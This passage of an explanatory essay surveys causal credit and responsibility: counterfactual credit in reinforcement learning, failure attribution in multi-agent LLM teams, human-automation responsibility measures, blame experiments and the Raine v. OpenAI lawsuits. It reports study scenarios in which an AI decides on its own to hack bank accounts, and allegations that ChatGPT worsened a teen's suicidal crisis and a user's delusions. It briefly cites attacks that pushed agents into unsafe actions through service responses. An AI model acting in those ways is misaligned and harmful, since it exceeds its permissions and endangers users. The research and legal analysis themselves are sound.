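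The pointless last move gets nothing, as it should. But the first move gets more credit in the lucky run than in the skill run. After a losing toss it would get −1/4, so its average credit on the luck branch is 0. Li and colleagues claim that the method gives the first move more credit for skill than for luck, which is true when we average over tosses but not for a single lucky win. The average is all a learning program needs, but someone asking how much one decision contributed to one success would still get a figure that includes luck.

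The credits also depend on when the coin is tossed. If the toss came after the last move, the method would redraw its result whenever that move changed, because it assumes that chance events after different actions are independent. The last move would then get 3/16 for a win and −3/16 for a loss. As with the sepsis simulator, other assumptions about chance would fit the same data but give different credits for a single run.

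Keeping the recorded chance events can make learning much faster. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss is worth 100 and the program's action is worth 1. The toss hides the action's effect if we compare two separate runs, but replaying one run with the same toss and a different action gives a difference of exactly 1.

A run of 100 actions has more than 10³⁰ possible sets of actions, so the method samples them. Each replay updates the credit of every action in the run, and in some tests one replay per run was enough.

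### What Li and colleagues prove and test

Li and colleagues set four requirements for causal credit:

- **Causal admissibility.** An action that isn't a cause of the outcome gets nothing.
- **Causal power.** An action that is a cause gets some credit, positive or negative.
- **Causal normality.** Among actions with equal effects, one gets more credit if the alternatives to it were more probable, and less if the program would have taken it anyway.
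- **Effect scaling.** With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They present a proof that their credits meet all four, but the argument for causal power has a gap. It shows that at least one of the differences being averaged isn't zero, but positive and negative differences can cancel, leaving an average of zero. This happens in their game if the luck branch gives a reward three times in four. Choosing the skill branch then raises the expected reward by 1/8 if the winning last move is kept, and lowers it by 1/8 if the last move is random. The first move therefore gets 0 credit in the skill run, even though it affected the chance of winning.

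Li and colleagues also argue that a program can train on these credits instead of the original reward without changing which policy is best. The credits in a run add up to its reward minus the reward in a replay where the baseline makes every choice. The baseline chooses afresh in that replay, so subtracting the replay's reward doesn't change, on average, which recorded actions the program should reinforce. However, giving every action the whole reward also preserves the best policy, so this property doesn't show that the shares are right.

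The practical benefit is faster learning. Li and colleagues added their credits to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and tested the combination on small games. In one game, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and every reward includes random noise about ten times as large as that effect. The combination learned the right action in 100% of runs. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that credits each action with the rewards that follow it, succeeded in about 58%, and ordinary PPO in about 5%.

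In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck game without added noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. With moderate noise, the new method outperformed all ten other methods. Another game required up to 25 correct moves in a row and, at each step, offered a smaller, immediate reward for giving up. All the programs started with one successful run in memory. The new method, combined with a rule for revisiting the most important past runs, was the only one that kept working on chains longer than 10. But it used 16 replays per run in this game, so it didn't save simulation time overall.

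The method needs a simulator that can restart from any point. That is easy to provide for a game, but the clinic can't rerun its patient's treatment from January with another drug.

### Compared with what?

The same action can get very different credit under different baselines. Li and colleagues show this with a small maze in which the program must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. When the baseline is random actions, almost every step gets similar credit, because a mistake at any point would probably have prevented success. Credit falls only after the door is open, when even a program acting at random might reach the goal by chance.

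They then compared the same solution with a program that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. Once the door was open, that program would also have walked correctly to the goal, so the steps after the door get almost no credit. Picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the program would have got wrong share the credit equally. Picking up the key earns no immediate reward, but under both baselines it gets about as much credit as opening the door five steps later.

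The effect is stranger when the baseline is what the program itself usually does. If the program in the skill-and-luck game learns always to make the winning last move, that move's credit in the skill run falls from 3/8 to 0, because the program would have made it anyway. The move is still as necessary as before.

Advice raises the same choice. Suppose doctors at the clinic follow any recommendation they get, and patients recover if they get the right drug. Without advice, the doctors find it in 80 cases out of 100. With an average adviser they prescribe it in 90, and with this AI in 98. The credit for one recommendation is the outcome minus the chance of recovery under the baseline:

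| Baseline | Credit for a right recommendation | Credit for a wrong one | Total over 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.20 | −0.80 | 18 |
| An average adviser | 0.10 | −0.90 | 8 |
| What this AI usually recommends | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0 |

A clinic deciding whether to use any AI needs the first row, and one choosing between products needs the second. The third row is useful for training, since it shows which recommendations went better or worse than usual. It doesn't measure the AI's overall value, because any adviser compared with its own current habits has an average credit of zero, however good it is.

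### Which agent made the team fail

Many AI systems now consist of several agents, which are LLM-based programs that can take actions such as searching the web or running code. One agent may plan the work while others carry it out. When the system fails, its developers want to know which agent made the mistake and at which step.

Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025, tests whether software can find out. It contains 184 failed runs. According to Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, 126 of them came from teams designed by an algorithm and averaged 8.7 steps, while 58 came from teams designed by people and averaged 51.6 steps.

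The target is the decisive error, which *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest step at which taking a correct action and rerunning everything after it would have turned the failure into a success. This is the but-for test with an added rule that assigns all the blame to the earliest qualifying step. When there are many chances to prevent a failure, as there were in the sepsis simulations, the rule ignores all but the first. An overdetermined failure, such as one where two agents independently make mistakes that would each ruin the result, can also have no decisive error under this definition.

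Jin and colleagues compared several ways of finding the decisive step:

| Method | Accuracy, algorithm-designed teams | Accuracy, human-designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole record at once | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging one step at a time | 32% | 19% |
| CHIEF, which builds a causal graph from the record | 40% | 24% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |

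ReCast trains a smaller network to recognise the decisive step from an LLM's internal activations as it processes the record, rather than prompting the LLM to name the step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher overall accuracy in its own tests, with the right step found in 50.0% of cases and the right agent in 72.3%. Finding the agent is easier because one agent usually takes many steps.

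Longer records take more computation to search. CoLFA reduces that computation by following the points where one agent hands work to another. Luo and colleagues tested it on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. With two different LLMs, it was 1.84% to 3.26% more accurate than the best competing method and processed 66% to 90% less text.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), which contains 12,326 failures. Each was made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error, so its cause is known. ReCast found the inserted error in 91% of the text-based test cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna found it in 64% when judging one step at a time. But ReCast had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and random guessing scored 26%. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise than those agents make themselves.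 Although each run has only one inserted error, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some have several acceptable answers.

### Reading a record or running it again

Most of these methods judge a run by reading its record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Of the attacks that succeeded in making agents do something unsafe, 84.9% arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

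One proposal is to save the system partway through a run, change only the suspect part of the history, and let the same agent continue. To trust the result, one also has to check that an unchanged copy would continue as the original did.

This check can fail in a way that is easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, and ran five copies of each. A fixed program, not a language model, chose every action. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files didn't record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

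The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would not have revealed the problem. If a language model had been choosing the actions, the different tool failures might have led it to act very differently.

### Removing one agent at a time

Developers can also use credit to train a team of LLM agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner, which divides a question into subtasks, and the workers that carry them out. The planner and workers are copies of one LLM with different instructions. Each agent's reward combines the team's success (weighted 0.9), the agent's own contribution (0.9) and whether it used its tools correctly (0.1).

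The method is named after the Shapley value, but averaging over coalitions would take too much computing, so it instead hides one worker's output, keeps the others', and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The worker gets 1 if the team was right only with its help, −1 if the team was right only without it, and 0 if it made no difference. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as 0.

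This is the but-for test again, so if two workers independently find the fact the team needs, each gets 0, as the advice and the doctor's judgement did in the two-opinions history. If both workers are necessary, each gets 1, and the credits add up to twice the team's success.

SHARP still improved the teams' results. Across four question-answering benchmarks, its average score was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best method that rewarded only the team's success. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60%, and crediting only the workers gave 48.00%. The MuSiQue test had 200 questions, so the full improvement is seven or eight more correct answers. Training took about twice as long per batch, but the finished system used about 9% less text per question.

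After training, 12.96% of the workers' contributions were useful by this test and 4.40% were harmful. Removing the other 83% or so made no difference. The paper suggests that much of this work may be redundant, but a worker that provides a backup also scores 0. A team that learns to drop such workers saves money but may become less reliable when another worker makes a mistake.

The credits are also only as reliable as the grading. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties didn't yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. Without that report, the planner's reasoning pointed towards the Democratic-Republicans, a party that formed later. The paper lists the worker as harmful, although its statement about parties was correct.

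## A control room and a loan office: people deciding with an automated aid

A person who always does what an automated system recommends can be as redundant as the LLM workers whose removal changed nothing. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an example at a cheese factory in Israel. The factory keeps its milk in 30 containers. When a sensor reports that one is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report that a container is empty when it still holds milk, and the operator ruins the milk if he presses the button.

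The milk would have been saved if he had not pressed the button, so his action is a but-for cause of the loss. Douer and colleagues used another measure, under which his responsibility is zero.

### Measuring what the human adds

The measure comes from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), whose main example is autonomous weapons. Governments often promise to keep a human "in the loop" with such weapons, and Douer and Meyer wanted to calculate how much that human contributes. They set aside moral responsibility, legal responsibility and the duties that come with a job.

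Their measure uses entropy, which is a way to quantify uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has 0. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, since we can usually guess the result.

Now let X be the person's action and Y the system's output. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the output. When the person has the final say, the person's responsibility is

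H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose the clinic's AI recommends one drug for half the patients and another for the rest, and the doctor follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. She prescribes each drug half the time, so H(X) is 1. Once we know the recommendation, we can predict her choice with 90% accuracy, so H(X&#124;Y) is 0.47 and her responsibility is 47%.

| How often the doctor follows the AI | Uncertainty left once we know the advice | Her responsibility |
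|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| Always | 0 | 0% |
| Never | 0 | 0% |

A doctor who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would be in the first row, with full responsibility. A doctor who always prescribed the opposite drug would be in the last row, with none, because we could still predict her choice exactly from the advice. The measure therefore captures how far her choices vary independently of the AI's output, but not whether they were good or whether she was at fault.

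We can't assign the remainder to the AI either. Suppose the doctor always makes up her mind before she sees the advice, as in the two-opinions history, and she and the AI always agree. Her responsibility is 0, but so is the AI's unique contribution, which we calculate by swapping X and Y.

### Why the operator gets zero

At the factory, an alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that, from memory, they could tell correctly 90% of the time whether a container still held milk. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and walking over to inspect an empty one costs 750 shekels because it delays production by 15 minutes.

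Suppose the operator thinks an alert is false. There is still a 99.8% chance that the container is empty, because sensor faults are so rare. An inspection would therefore cost 748 shekels on average, while obeying the alert would cost 11. The best policy is to obey every alert. The alert then completely determines the action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's responsibility are both 0.

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five members of staff and asked them to rate the operator's responsibility from 0% to 100%. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five rated his responsibility as low, but the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker held him fully responsible. In the third, the operator suspected a false alert and went to look, but the alert was correct. Most of the staff thought he was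 right to check, but three of the five still held him responsible for the delay.

Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers call the ratings anecdotal. They suggest that observers may put too much weight on the person and too little on the situation. They warn that factories may blame operators who were right to trust the system.

The supervisor did have an argument about the first incident. He had filled the container himself half an hour earlier, and he thought the operator should have called him. A full container usually lasts four hours, so knowing this would have given the operator a strong reason to doubt the alert. But the control room gets more than 140 such alerts a day, and obeying false ones costs little more than 1 shekel per alert on average, so calling about every alert would waste more than it saved. Displaying the time of the last filling beside each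 alert would give the operator the same information at almost no cost, and whoever designs the control room makes that choice.

### From many decisions to one

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two classes with help from software of varying quality. The measure's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually added and how much they thought they had added, except when participants were bad at the task and had much better software. These participants relied on the software too little, which made their responsibility higher than it should have been and their decisions worse.

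Entropy requires a record of many decisions, but an inquiry into an accident usually concerns only one. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two other measures for a single past event. One measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities that a rational person would reach using the system's output alone, their own observations alone, or both:

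D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, own)]

Here D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

In one example, a system warns a person of a problem. The chance that the problem is real is 72% given only the warning, 1% given only the person's own observation, and 8% given both. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's, so the person's share of the information is 79%.

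The other measure scores how reasonable the action was:

e^(U − U*)

U is the expected value of the chosen action, and U* is the expected value of the best available action. In the example, the expected value is 7.6 for ignoring the warning and −8.4 for acting on it. The person ignores the warning and gets the maximum score of 1, although the problem turns out to be real.

Separating the quality of a decision from its result is sensible, but the score depends on the units. At the factory, inspecting a container after a suspicious alert costs 737 shekels more on average than obeying. The inspection scores practically 0 if we measure value in shekels, but 0.48 if we measure it in thousands of shekels. Changing the unit doesn't change which action is rated best, but it does change how unreasonable the other one appears.

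Another difficulty with the entropy measure is that it assumes the person and the system behave consistently, but people learn and get tired, and developers update software. Douer and Meyer recommend using only data from periods of stable behaviour. In their laboratory work, they left out the trials in which participants were still learning. A clinic would have to start a new record whenever an update changed how its AI gave advice.

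### Errors that the AI should have flagged

The entropy measure depends on what the human added. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin instead judge the AI by what it should have done, in a rule for systems that flag uncertain cases for a human. They call an error inevitable if a human working alone would also have made it, and avoidable if not.

The researchers tried this on software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used a simple neural network as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor, so they could check what the "doctor" would have decided about every image.

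| Error | Who is responsible | Number in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |
| Inevitable, flagged | The human | 2 |
| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |

The AI and the designers are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, including 83 that flagging would not have prevented. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin accept that this seems counterintuitive, but reply that an AI should always consider whether a human could help. This resembles the reasoning behind the degree of blame, since the AI could not have known that the doctor would also be wrong.

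By that reasoning, though, the result shouldn't matter. An AI that should have flagged a case but didn't has failed in the same duty even if its answer happens to be right, yet the rule applies only to errors. Under the rule, an AI can also be responsible for an error when it had good reason not to flag the case. If an AI is 99% sure about each of 10,000 cases and its confidence is accurate, it will make about 100 errors, but sending all 10,000 cases to doctors might do more harm than good. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin think the 83 errors suggest overconfidence. That is plausible, but we would need to compare the AI's confidence with its accuracy to confirm it.

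The classes also don't work well for advice. Suppose the AI flags an X-ray and suggests the wrong diagnosis, and a doctor who would have been right alone accepts it. The error is avoidable by definition, so the rule holds the AI and the designers of the flagging responsible. But the AI did flag the case for review, and the rule assigns no responsibility to the doctor who made the decision. This problem could not arise in the X-ray test, because the network standing in for the doctor was an image classifier with no tendency to defer.

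Their second test, on grading school essays, measures only the overall blameworthiness of using AI. GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders, and the combined grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the original human grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers subtract this score from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. This method treats the human grades as correct by definition, so it counts every disagreement against the AI.

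### Sharing responsibility for a bad loan

A bank employee and an AI process loan applications together. An audit finds that their team has discriminated against some applicants, but nobody knows which of them made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave stories like this to 1,801 people in four experiments. For comparison, some participants read the same story with a second employee in place of the AI. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two team members, where 50 means an equal split.

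| Wrongdoing and the person judged | Responsibility when paired with an AI | Responsibility when paired with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, oneself (first experiment) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified financial records, an employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers, an employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay, oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination, an employee (fourth experiment) | 64.1 | 55.1 |
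| Discrimination, oneself (fourth experiment) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Participants assigned between 7 and 13 points more responsibility to people paired with an AI than to people paired with a colleague. The increase was similar for serious and minor harms, and it appeared even when participants were judging themselves. Even so, participants in the first experiment assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

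Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less autonomous. An employee can question or override a decision, while an AI works within limits that others set. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as more autonomous when the other team member was an AI. Differences in these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points of responsibility.

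This is only moderate support for the explanation, because the participants rated autonomy after they assigned responsibility. Some may have decided that the employee was to blame and then rated the employee as more autonomous to match. Changing how much autonomy the AI has in the story would be a better test. The researchers tested two other explanations. Participants who imagined working with an AI did not feel significantly more threatened by it, and their views about whether the AI had a mind did not predict how they assigned responsibility.

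### When everyone knows what the AI did

In the loan stories, participants had to guess who was at fault. Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes five experiments in which participants were told who was at fault. A user and an AI both play a part in hacking bank accounts, and participants rate from 0 to 100 how far each caused the losses. The two ratings are separate, so they need not add up to 100.

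| What happened | Human's rating as a cause | AI's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The human asks the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI decides by itself both to get money and to hack | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells the human to hack the accounts | 56 (AI), see next column | 84 (human) |
| The AI asks the human to make money, and he decides to hack | 27 (AI), see next column | 93 (human) |

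The last two rows reverse the roles, so there the first figure is the AI's rating and the second is the human's.

When the AI chose to hack, participants rated it as more of a cause than the user. But they rated a human who made the same choice higher still (93 compared with 80), and a human who only asked for money higher than an AI that did so (51 compared with 27). In the loan experiments, participants also gave a person more responsibility than an AI in the same position. Autonomy can't be the whole explanation, because the AI's rating was no higher when it chose the goal as well as the means.

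The user's rating also depended on how the AI was described. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but his rating fell from 51 to 25. Separate groups of participants gave the two ratings, but the drop is large. Mentioning the AI's developer also lowered the user's rating but changed the AI's only a little.

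### A late commute and a heavy box

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024), fifty participants watched 16 simulated commutes in which a woman and an AI shared the driving and arrived too late. The AI had information about traffic jams, and the woman had information about closed roads. Once on each trip, the AI prompted her to say who should drive the rest of the way.

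The trips came in pairs that looked the same but differed in whether her other choice would have got them there on time. Participants gave her about 6 points more responsibility when the other choice would have worked, although the uncertainty range for this difference just included zero. A model based on how reasonable the other choice was and whether it would have worked matched the average ratings of her responsibility well (correlation 0.83). For the AI, a simpler model based only on how long it had driven did better (correlation 0.96).

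These averages hide large differences between people. Of six models of the woman's responsibility, the one that fit best overall was the best fit for only 3 of the 50 participants. A model based on how long she had driven was the best fit for 21.

Language models may use yet another standard. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, asked three OpenAI models from 2024 to assign credit and blame to pairs of contestants lifting a box. When both contestants lifted with equal force but one was weaker and had to try harder, people gave the weaker one more credit, while the models gave both about the same. People's judgements depended on how hard the contestants tried and could have tried, while the models' depended mainly on the force each contestant produced.

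The difference is easy to miss, because GPT-4's credit ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. Someone who checked only the overall agreement might trust GPT-4 to divide a bonus, and discover the problem only when effort and output didn't match. The result may not hold for current models, or for models that can reason before giving a rating. The models tested couldn't do so, because the researchers took each rating from the probabilities of the model's next word.

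### Using people's judgements to test a rule

Such experiments can help predict whom managers or jurors will blame. They can also reveal what a rule leaves out. If people consistently care about effort, for example, anyone proposing a rule that ignores it should explain why.

Participants' ratings can't establish that a rule for dividing responsibility is correct. In the fourth loan experiment, participants gave an employee paired with an AI 64 points of responsibility, but gave themselves only 56 in the same position. No rule can agree with both ratings unless responsibility depends on who is judging. The ratings also depend on how the question is asked, because a slider shifts any responsibility taken from the AI onto the employee, whereas separate ratings allow both to be high.

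It is also hard to say whether participants were wrong to assign about 10 extra points of responsibility to people paired with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think participants should have split the responsibility equally, since the stories gave no reason to blame either team member more. But the stories left open who had the final say. If the employee could overrule the AI but not a colleague, the extra responsibility might be justified. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that employers state who can override an AI and keep a log of its recommendations, which would reduce guesswork when a loan goes wrong.

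## Raine v. OpenAI: how a court decides whether a chatbot caused a death

Participants in the loan experiments could set a slider wherever they liked, but a court assigns percentages of responsibility only after answering a series of yes-or-no questions. A single "no" can end the case before that step.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It cited risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT, said the chatbot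 had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and blamed his misuse of the product.

In early December 2026 the case was still at the pretrial stage. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it to 11 other suits against OpenAI on 3 February, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. The order also paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over, a role now held by Ethan Schulman. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December and described a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the strict liability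 claims would fail, but the negligence claims could continue.

### From "but for" to "substantial factor"

A California jury would use the causal test from *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a Supreme Court of California case about a drowning. A family took their son Luis and his friend Damechie, a 12-year-old who could not swim, to a lake. Luis pushed Damechie into deep water on a paddleboard and rocked it. The board tipped over and Damechie drowned. A jury found Luis and his parents negligent, but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death.

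The trial judge had used the phrase "proximate cause" to explain the but-for test. The Supreme Court disapproved the instruction because it could make jurors look for whatever was closest to the death in time or place. In a study the court cited, 23% of people misunderstood the phrase, and some of them thought it meant "approximate cause". The court told judges to ask instead whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

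Under the current standard instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2003), conduct is a substantial factor if reasonable people would think it contributed to the harm. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause.

The two tests usually agree, but they can differ in cases of overdetermination, where neither cause passes the but-for test. Suppose the clinic's drug had harmed the patient instead of curing him. In the two-opinions history, the advice and the doctor's judgement could each be a substantial factor, even though the harm would still have happened if only one of them had been absent.

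The advice-first history is less clear, because the doctor never used their backup judgement. In a case of preemption like this, the answer may depend on whether the judge includes the optional last sentence of the standard instruction, under which conduct is not a substantial factor "if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct". The doctor would have chosen the same drug without the advice, so a jury that heard this sentence would have to excuse the advice, while a jury that didn't might find that the advice was a cause.

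The word "substantial" also adds a question of degree to a yes-or-no test. The court in *Mitchell* warned against using the word to excuse a defendant whose contribution was necessary but small, because comparative fault, which is decided later, already accounts for small contributions. So if Adam would have lived without OpenAI's alleged failings, the company should not escape liability just because other causes mattered more.

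### What each side says would have happened

For the product claim, the natural baseline is the same chatbot without the alleged defect. For negligence, it is a company that took reasonable care. The parents do not have to compare what happened with a world without ChatGPT. One specific alternative is a chatbot with a safeguard described in the complaint. According to Bloomberg Government, the suit says OpenAI already had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

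The parents' causal claim is then that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had stopped those conversations. OpenAI's answer, read as a counterfactual, is that he would probably have died anyway because the danger came from elsewhere. The parents must persuade the jury that their version is more likely true than not, while OpenAI doesn't have to prove its own.

Adam's medical records, and what he told other people before he began using ChatGPT, could show how much danger he was already in. But most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so a history of such thoughts would not establish that he would have died without the chatbot.

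The chat record is unusually detailed and, unlike the clinic's file, shows the order of events. In their amended complaint, the parents allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards in February 2025. They also allege that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and that the proportion containing self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%. This pattern would be expected whether the chatbot was making him worse or he was getting worse for other reasons and confiding in it more. Evidence from outside the chats, such as his sleep, schoolwork and contact with friends, might help a jury decide between these explanations.

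ChatGPT's 100 or more directions to seek help support OpenAI's account of what its product did, but they are weaker evidence about what a safer product would have achieved. They suggest that another direction to seek help might not have changed the outcome, but they don't show that ending the conversation would also have failed. The count also leaves out what ChatGPT wrote in its other messages.

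An expert could run the same version of the software on Adam's messages with stricter safeguards. That would show how its first reply would have changed, but Adam might then have written a different next message, and nobody can rerun his side of the conversation. OpenAI might also be able to compare users before and after a change in the safeguards. That could estimate the average effect of the change, but not whether it would have made a difference for one person. Courts try to infer that from group rates by asking whether the risk doubled.

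### Adam's own act and what OpenAI could foresee

Even if the jury finds that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, a later act can end the company's liability. Under *Maupin v. Widling*, a 1987 decision of a California appeal court, a third person's later negligence ends the first party's liability if the negligent act, or the kind of harm it caused, was unforeseeable or extraordinary.

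Suicide has its own line of cases. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court made liability depend on self-control. If negligence leaves someone able to understand the act and stop himself, his suicide counts as an independent cause and the negligent party is not liable. If the negligence causes a mental illness that produces an uncontrollable impulse, the negligent party may be liable. Applying this rule requires a second counterfactual, whether he could have done otherwise in the state he was in.

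Courts treat hospitals more strictly, because preventing a patient from harming himself can be part of their job. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. These rulings on duty also affect the causal question, because a company with a duty to guard against an act can hardly use that act to excuse its failure. The Raines would want a court to see ChatGPT as closer to the hospital, while OpenAI would prefer the comparison with the church.

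Foreseeability, like degree of blame, depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known beforehand. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, the company's systems had detected signs of the danger, whether or not any employee saw them.

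OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier risk factors could work against it here. The more clearly he described them to ChatGPT, the more likely he would have been in danger without the chatbot, but the easier his death was to foresee. ChatGPT's directions to seek help also support OpenAI's defense while making the death easier to foresee, because they show that the software had detected a risk.

The company is in a different position when a user hides a plan. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned.

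### Where yes or no becomes a percentage

Comparative fault is the first step that produces a percentage. In *Mitchell*, the defendants argued that Damechie and his parents were partly to blame, but the jury never considered how to divide the fault because it had already answered "no" on causation.

The jury sets the percentages, or the judge does if there is no jury. Under California's standard instruction, jurors assign a percentage of responsibility to each person on the verdict form whose fault was a substantial factor, and the percentages must total 100. This meets the adding-up requirement, but jurors have no formula, such as the Shapley value, for choosing the percentages.

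A percentage of fault is different from a probability of causation. Jurors who think there is a 51% chance that the company caused the death can assign it 90% of the fault, but if they think the chance is 49%, the company pays nothing. Under the English rule of proportionate shares, each employer instead pays in proportion to its contribution to the risk.

The form has no line for an illness, because an illness can't be at fault. The jury therefore can't assign a share of fault to Adam's earlier risk factors, although OpenAI could still win the whole case at the causation step with its argument about them. The risk factors might also reduce the total damages, for example if they had shortened Adam's life expectancy. The form has no line for ChatGPT either, so the jury has to decide how far OpenAI was at fault for ChatGPT's behaviour.

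Under California's Civil Code, each defendant pays for non-economic damages, such as the loss of a child's companionship, only in proportion to its own fault. For economic losses, such as lost financial support, the family can collect the whole amount from any one defendant, after a deduction for the fault of the person who died. In a hypothetical case, a family loses $1 million in support and $4 million in companionship, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to a company, 30% to the person who died and 10% to someone else. The company owes up to $700,000 for the lost support and $2.4 million for the lost companionship. Its total of up to $3.1 million is 62% of the family's losses, slightly more than its share of the fault.

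It is debatable whether a court should assign a suicidal teenager any percentage of the fault. If the company had a duty to protect him from suicide, reducing the damages because he killed himself would remove part of that protection.

### One set of conversations and two deaths

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the Connecticut home they shared. Fortune (2025) reported that her heirs were suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions and helped direct them at her. That suit is one of the 12 that the San Francisco court coordinated in February. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court over his suicide. Its complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, uses the but-for test, alleging that the deaths "would not have occurred but for Mr. Soelberg's 'relationship' with ChatGPT".

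OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the case because of the state proceedings. Daily Journal (2026) reported that he refused on 13 April, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue. His order addressed which court should proceed, not what caused either death.

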